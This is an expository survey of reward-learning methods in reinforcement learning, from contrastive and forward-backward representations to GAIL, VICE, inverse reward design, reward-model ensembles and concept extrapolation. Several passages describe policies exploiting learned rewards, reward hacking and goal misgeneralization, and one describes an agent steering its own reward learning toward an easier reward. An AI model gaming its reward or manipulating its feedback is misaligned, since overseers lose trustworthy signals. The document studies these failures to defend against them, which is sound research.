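Two scenes can have similar vectors even though getting from one to the other takes a long time. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train representations on runs with recorded actions so that the representations' inner product measures how well an action leads to a goal.

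The basic idea is to give a network a state s, an action a and a candidate future state g. In half of the examples, g comes from later in the same run, and in the other half it is a random state from the data. The network learns to tell the two cases apart using the score φ(s, a)·ψ(g). For the best possible classifier, this score equals

log[p(g | s, a)/p(g)],

where p(g | s, a) is the probability of drawing g from the states that follow the action and p(g) is its share of all the data. Suppose the middle drawer is open in 2% of all frames, in 20% of the frames that follow a pull on its handle, and in 4% of those that follow a push on the cabinet. The pull scores log 10, or 2.3, and the push scores log 2, or 0.7.

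The policy uses this score as a value for choosing actions and does not collect it as a reward at each step, so the method avoids the error that led policies to wait beside the drawer. The underlying reward is for being in the goal state, so there is no learned reward to exploit. However, the policy can still choose an action whose value the network overestimates.

Eysenbach and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier non-contrastive methods, including when the agent learned from a fixed dataset. The method suits goals that a designer can specify as a state to reach, but it provides no direct way to express an instruction such as "open the drawer, but stay away from the laptop".

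### A reward that arrives later

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) introduced forward-backward (FB) representations, which can in principle handle both parts of that instruction. The agent trains on a large, varied set of recorded movements before anyone chooses a reward. Once a reward is chosen, the agent computes a single average to get a policy for it.

The method uses the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the discounted number of times the agent will visit s′ after taking action a in state s. Multiplying each entry by the reward r(s′) and adding up the results gives the value of the action. FB approximates the measure with two learned vectors,

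M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′)·ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is the share of the dataset in state s′. The forward vector F describes where the agent is heading, and the backward vector B describes a state as a destination. The number z tells the policy which task to perform; it is itself a vector, as long as F and B.

If we multiply both sides by r(s′) and add over all states, the right-hand side becomes F(s, a, z)·z with

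z = E[r(s)B(s)],

where the average is over the dataset. In each state, the policy then picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. During pretraining, the agent practises with many random values of z, so a policy for the new reward already exists. If the approximation were exact, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, confirm that this policy would be optimal for any reward. With vectors of finite length in a continuous world, the guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the entries of B.

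### Four states and two features

A small example shows what happens to other rewards. Suppose the dataset contains four equally common states, B has two entries, and only the first state has a reward. Then

z = ¼·1·(1, 1) = (0.25, 0.25).

*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) gives the reward that the policy for z maximises in place of the original:

R_z(s) = B(s)ᵀ E[BBᵀ]⁻¹ z.

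Here E[BBᵀ] is the identity matrix, so R_z(s) is just B(s)·z.

| State | B(s) | Intended reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | 0 | −0.5 |

The first state still scores highest, but the fourth now carries a penalty that nobody intended. To find the cause, write b₁ and b₂ for the two entries of B. The intended reward is

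¼(1 + b₁ + b₂ + b₁b₂),

while the recovered one is ¼(b₁ + b₂). Losing the constant does no harm if all runs have the same length, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. The loss of b₁b₂ does matter. Suppose the agent can either enter state 2 for certain or take a route that ends in state 1 with a probability of 40% and in state 4 otherwise. The intended reward favours the risky route by 0.4 to 0, but under the recovered reward it averages −0.1, so the agent turns it down.

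Some rewards are recovered much less accurately. If state 4 has an intended reward of 0.9, the recovered rewards become 0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05, so state 4, the second-best state, ranks below two states with zero intended reward. More reward labels wouldn't help, because z is already exact. The error is the residual ε from the bound on the loss, and only a richer B can reduce it.

A recovered reward can be wrong and still produce the right policy. For n states arranged in a ring, Touati and colleagues show that two features, the sine and cosine of the position, are enough for an agent to reach any chosen state by the shortest route. The recovered reward is spread smoothly around the goal instead of concentrated on it, but it still increases toward the goal. On a flat maze, by contrast, the coordinates x and y describe the agent's position perfectly, and would score perfectly on a probe for position,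 but they make poor reward features. A reward of the form ax + by always increases in one direction, so it can't pick out a goal in the middle.

### How well forward-backward methods work

Touati and colleagues tested FB on 13 tasks with simulated bodies and a maze, using vectors of 50 or 100 numbers. For most tasks, 10,000 states with known rewards were enough to set z. FB scored 81% as high as a standard algorithm trained on the true reward with the same data, and 85% on the best dataset. The best of ten alternatives that learned their features separately reached 74%. These scores measure the true reward, so they include any damage from errors in the recovered one, but they don't show how that damage would change with more optimisation.

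*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that FB needs at least as many features as there are state-action pairs to represent every reward exactly. With fewer features, the error in its value estimates is always arbitrarily large for some rewards.

They also doubt that FB training converges. F predicts the future under a policy that depends on F, so each update changes the target for the next one. In a world with three states and three actions, FB still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps. Adding a constant to the reward should leave the policy's preferences unchanged, but FB's predictions failed this test too, though by a small margin.

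A simpler version, one-step FB, predicts the future only under the policy that collected the data. This gives training a fixed target, and the errors almost vanished in the same small world. One-step FB scored higher than FB in eight of ten groups of tasks and lower in the other two. The average gain is 24% according to the abstract and a factor of 1.4 according to the main text. The largest increase by far, from 246 to 645, was on a simulated four-legged robot. However, one-step FB improves on the data-collecting policy only once, which may not be enough for tasks that need a long chain of improvements.

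Recent work applies FB to much larger problems. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) uses unlabelled motion recordings to keep a simulated humanoid's movements natural. *BFM-Zero* (2025) controls a real Unitree G1 humanoid with a single policy that can be given a motion to copy, a goal or a reward without retraining, though pretraining still required hand-written reward terms. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) searches the space of z for many different good behaviours. This search can choose only among behaviours the model has already learned, which probably leaves less room for exploits than adjusting all of a network's weights.

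However, FB has no built-in safeguard against estimation errors. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) observes that such methods treat the reward as fully known, so the policy may go to the state with the highest estimated reward and stay there. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that learning from a fixed dataset can produce errors for actions outside it. If a state with little data nearby is overestimated, the policy will tend to go there.

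### Retraining the reward against the policy

The designer can learn the features and the reward together from demonstrations. Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), or GAIL, trains a discriminator on states and actions from the demonstrations and from the current policy. The discriminator's output, D, is the estimated probability that an example came from a demonstration. The policy receives a reward of −log(1 − D), and training alternates between the two networks.

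If the discriminator receives equal numbers of both kinds of example, its best possible output is

D = p_demo/(p_demo + p_policy),

where the two terms are the frequencies of that state and action in each source. Suppose a particular arm pose makes up 1% of the demonstrations and 1% of the policy's behaviour. D is then 0.5 and the reward 0.69. If the policy comes to spend 20% of its time in that pose, D falls to 0.05 after retraining, and so does the reward. A frozen reward would keep paying 0.69.

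Overusing any behaviour therefore lowers its reward, and a behaviour that never occurs in the demonstrations soon receives almost none. Nobody has to identify an exploit first, but the discriminator must be able to recognise it. An exploit can still go undetected if the discriminator's features are the same for it as for demonstrated behaviour.

The same feedback makes training unstable. Suppose half of the demonstrations go round an obstacle on the left and half on the right, while the policy goes left 90% of the time. The retrained discriminator gives D = 0.36 for left and 0.83 for right, so the policy shifts to the right. If it shifts too far before the next discriminator update, left then scores higher and the policy swings back. Smaller policy updates help, as does training the discriminator on a mixture of recent and older policy behaviour.

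A discriminator can also become too accurate. If it perfectly separates the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations, the policy receives almost no reward whatever it does, and so gets no guidance. This is a particular risk with pixels and few demonstrations, because the discriminator can rely on irrelevant details, such as a shadow present during filming. When Damani and colleagues retrained their discriminators, it helped on puzzles but caused instability on stories.

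The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so a policy can also increase its total reward by making a run last longer. As with the cosine reward, holding the drawer's handle can then earn more reward than opening the drawer. Retraining reduces this incentive as holding the handle becomes more common, but giving all runs the same length is safer.

In Ho and Ermon's experiments, GAIL came close to the demonstrator's performance on most control tasks, as measured by the simulator's true reward. But a perfect imitator would also reproduce the demonstrator's faults. Once the policy matches the demonstrations, the discriminator D outputs 0.5 everywhere, so it is useless as a reward for training another policy.

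### Examples of success

Sometimes a designer can photograph the desired result but can't demonstrate how to achieve it. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), or VICE, by Fu, Singh and colleagues, needs only examples of successful outcomes. It trains a classifier with these examples as positives and the states that the policy visits as negatives. It retrains the classifier as the policy changes.

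A classifier trained only once, like GORDON's, has no training examples of the policy's later mistakes, whereas VICE turns each new mistake into a training example. If the policy learns to open the upper drawer and the classifier initially classifies the result as a success, VICE soon adds many of those frames to the negatives.

Real successes become negatives too. If the policy's successes resemble the examples and make up a share q of its states, the best classifier scores them at

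1/(1 + q).

The score falls from 0.91 when the policy succeeds 10% of the time to 0.5 when it always succeeds. Failures score near zero, so successes still score higher. But a real success unlike any of the examples also scores near zero, and the policy will learn to avoid it. The examples therefore need to cover the different ways of succeeding.

In simulated tasks that included pushing an object, VICE did better than a classifier trained once beforehand. A 2019 follow-up by Singh, Yang and colleagues, *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, lets the robot occasionally ask a person to label a state that the classifier rates highly. This focuses the labelling on possible exploits and also moves real successes out of the negative class.

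### Teaching one feature at a time

People can also teach the features directly. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) starts with a robot arm whose reward is based on a few features. When a person pushes the arm in a way that none of these features can explain, the robot infers that a feature is missing and asks the person to teach it.

The person answers by moving the arm. To teach "closeness to the laptop", they start with its hand above the laptop and guide it away, so that the feature decreases along the whole path. Any two states on the path then form a comparison in which the earlier state should have the higher value. A path of 20 states gives 190 such pairs, and a small network can be trained on them with the same logistic loss used for preference rewards. Further loss terms encourage the network to give similar values to the starts of different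 paths, and similar values to their ends. The robot then adds the feature to its reward and learns the feature's weight from the person's corrections.

This method separates what a feature means from how much it matters, as Bobu and colleagues' similarity judgements do. It needs only a few minutes of guided movement for each feature. An ordinary demonstration contains less information about any one feature, because the person is pursuing all their preferences at once.

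The paths must vary, though, because if the person always lifts the hand while moving it away from the laptop, the network may learn height instead of distance. Paths in different directions and at a constant height would separate the two. The person also has to be able to produce the feature's high and low values by hand, which is possible for a cup's angle but not for the honesty of an answer.

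The experiments measured how well the learned features and rewards generalised to new states and did not test for over-optimisation. Teaching the robot a missing feature does address omission, the most damaging error in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. But the robot detects an omission only if someone corrects behaviour that depends on the missing feature.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

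*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with a reward that an engineer wrote and that worked well where they tested it. The paper treats this reward as evidence about what the engineer wanted, not as a definition of it. Inferring what the engineer wanted depends on knowing which environment the engineer had in mind.

Let the reward for a run be w·φ, where φ lists its total features. The engineer wrote the weights w̃, and the true weights w are unknown. Let φ̃ be the average features of the runs that w̃ produces in the training environment. The method assumes that engineers tend to write rewards that lead to good results there:

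P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β·w·φ̃),

where β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w)·exp(β·w·φ̃)/Z(w).

Here P(w) is the prior, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β·w·φ) over all the rewards the engineer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) prevents a set of weights from getting a higher posterior probability just because it gives every run a high reward.

In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training maps contained no lava, so the written reward doesn't penalise it, and the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every reward the engineer could have written. The lava weight therefore drops out of the formula, and the robot's belief about it stays the same as the prior.

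To use this uncertainty, the robot samples several sets of weights and chooses the route with the best worst case:

max over routes of min over w of w·φ(route).

Suppose each cell gives a reward of −1, and the extra reward for lava could be −5, 0 or 5. A short route crosses four dirt cells and two lava cells, while a long one crosses 12 dirt cells.

| Rule | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
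| Written reward | −6 | −12 |
| Average over possible weights | −6 | −12 |
| Worst case | −16 | −12 |

Only the worst-case rule makes the robot take a detour. Planning for the average reward gives the same result as the written reward, because it is equivalent to planning with the average weights.

A route's worst-case score also depends on the reference point it is measured from. If the designer measures every feature relative to one route, that route always scores zero, and the robot takes it unless another route is better under every sampled weight. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, the average behaviour in training worked best as the reference point. With that choice, the robot falls back on familiar behaviour when it is uncertain, much as a KL penalty keeps a policy near its reference.

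The robot also had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test maps, some lava cells looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that followed the written reward headed for these cells when they were closer than a real target. The cautious robot allowed for the possibility that the reward could equally well have used either sensor, so it went to a target that both recognised.

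The hardest test of inverse reward design removed the terrain labels and gave the robot 50 raw numbers for each cell. One version of the written reward was a linear function of those numbers, and the other used the outputs of a classifier for dirt, grass and target. Inverse reward design avoided lava in most runs with the raw numbers, but had much more trouble with the classifier. The classifier had to assign lava to one of its three familiar categories, which hid the evidence that the cell was unusual. A learned feature can therefore make a reward less robust if it discards evidence that an input is unfamiliar.

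These experiments measured the share of runs that touched lava, which doesn't depend on the written reward. They covered only small grid worlds, and the method has to solve many planning problems during inference. It also requires a prior that includes something close to the true reward, which is hard to satisfy when the features come from an untrained network. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the robot's uncertainty about the reward to decide what to ask the engineer.

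### Several rewards instead of one

The designer can apply the same caution to learned rewards with an ensemble, by fitting several reward models, for example with different random starting weights, and training the policy on the lowest of their scores. A milder version uses the average score minus a multiple of the variance. Some protection of this kind is necessary because the reward model has to stay reliable in whatever part of the output space the optimiser reaches, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, explains.

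If three models give an unfamiliar scene 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the policy receives 0.2. But if they give the wrong drawer 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60, it receives 0.60, which is still far above the average of 0.32 for all runs. An ensemble helps only with errors that its members don't share. For k models whose errors have variance σ² and correlation c, the error of the average has variance

σ²·(c + (1 − c)/k).

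With five models and independent errors, the typical error falls by 55%. At a correlation of 0.8, it falls by only 8%.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a gold reward model as Gao and colleagues had. Cautious scoring almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling and reduced it in reinforcement learning, where adding a small KL penalty prevented it. These experiments tracked a gold score as optimisation pressure increased, unlike the tests of RIG, forward-backward representations and inverse reward design.

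Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made the same error. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. If every reward is built on one pretrained encoder, and that encoder maps two different inputs to the same representation, every member of the ensemble will give them the same reward. A designer who has to train from scratch can at least give each member its own features, though members trained on the same labels will still inherit the labels' errors.

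More recent work uses uncertainty in different ways. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to weaken updates wherever the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) trains several versions of FB's forward vector and sends the agent to collect data where their predictions are most uncertain. This is the opposite of pessimism, and it makes sense while the agent is still gathering data in an environment where mistakes do little harm.

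### Asking which reading is meant

Taking the lowest of several scores is wasteful if asking one question could show which is right. Stuart Armstrong and others call the broader problem concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as extending a concept, feature or goal beyond the context that defined it. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong notes that an old concept sometimes has one real successor in a new setting and sometimes several. If there are several, more data from the old setting can't identify the intended one.

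The standard test comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which it runs past monsters to a coin. During training the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward. When the coin appears elsewhere, the agent often runs past it. Placing the coin at random in some training levels makes this less likely, but a designer has to know about the ambiguity to do that.

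In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) try to find the ambiguity automatically. Their agent first trained with rewards on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without any reward information. An algorithm called ACE compared images from the two sets of levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand side and one for getting the coin. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each reward and chose the coin. The agent then trained on that reward for another 100,000 steps.

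| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Moves right with random jumps | 55.5 |
| Ordinary training | 59.1 |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.4 |
| ACE, with the person's choice | 71.7 |

ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't check how it found these two candidates. A related published method, DivDis, trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled examples but make predictions on unlabelled ones that are as independent as possible. In the drawer task, the labelled examples might never include a run with the wrong drawer open. One classifier could then learn "a drawer is open" and another "the middle drawer is open". The two would disagree on unlabelled images of an open upper drawer, and a person could choose between them with one answer.

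The result is encouraging but limited. The agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The experiment didn't compare it with an agent trained for the same extra 100,000 steps on the true reward, so it's unclear how many of the misses came from the learned reward. The game also had only one ambiguity, with two natural readings, one of which was right. A real task may have dozens of ambiguities, and the right reading may not be among the candidates. The experiment didn't test whether the chosen reward would remain reliable after much longer training.

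Asking questions during training may also let an agent influence the reward it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues analyse this problem in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, for agents that learn a reward while optimising it. For instance, a robot that selects the images a person judges could get more reward by choosing images that lead to a reward function that is easier to satisfy. A selection rule that the policy can't affect would prevent this.

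### Matching the method to the resources

A designer can combine several of these methods, for example by learning features from the robot's own experience, fitting an ensemble to a few success labels, and asking a person about the states where the ensemble's predictions differ. Early stopping is still useful with any of them.

| What the designer has | Method | Main weakness | How researchers judged it |
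|---|---|---|---|
| Camera frames and a goal photograph | RIG | Small objects can vanish from the vectors | True distance to the goal |
| Runs with recorded actions and a goal state | Contrastive learning | Can't easily express conditions on the route | Success rate |
| Large, varied dataset, with a reward to come later | Forward-backward representations | Distorts rewards that its features can't express | Return under the given reward |
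| Full demonstrations | GAIL | Unstable training; copies the demonstrator's faults | Return under the simulator's reward |
| Examples of successful outcomes | VICE | Rejects successes unlike the examples | Success in simulation, compared with a fixed classifier |
| A person who can guide the robot | Feature-expansive reward learning | Only covers features that someone notices and can show | Accuracy of features and rewards on new states |
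| A written reward and the environment it was written for | Inverse reward design | Avoids good surprises; hard to scale | Share of runs that touched lava |
| Enough labels to fit several reward models | Pessimistic ensemble | Doesn't correct shared errors | Gold score under increasing optimisation |
| Labelled data, unlabelled new situations and a person to ask | Concept extrapolation | The right reading may be missing | Share of levels in which the agent got the coin |
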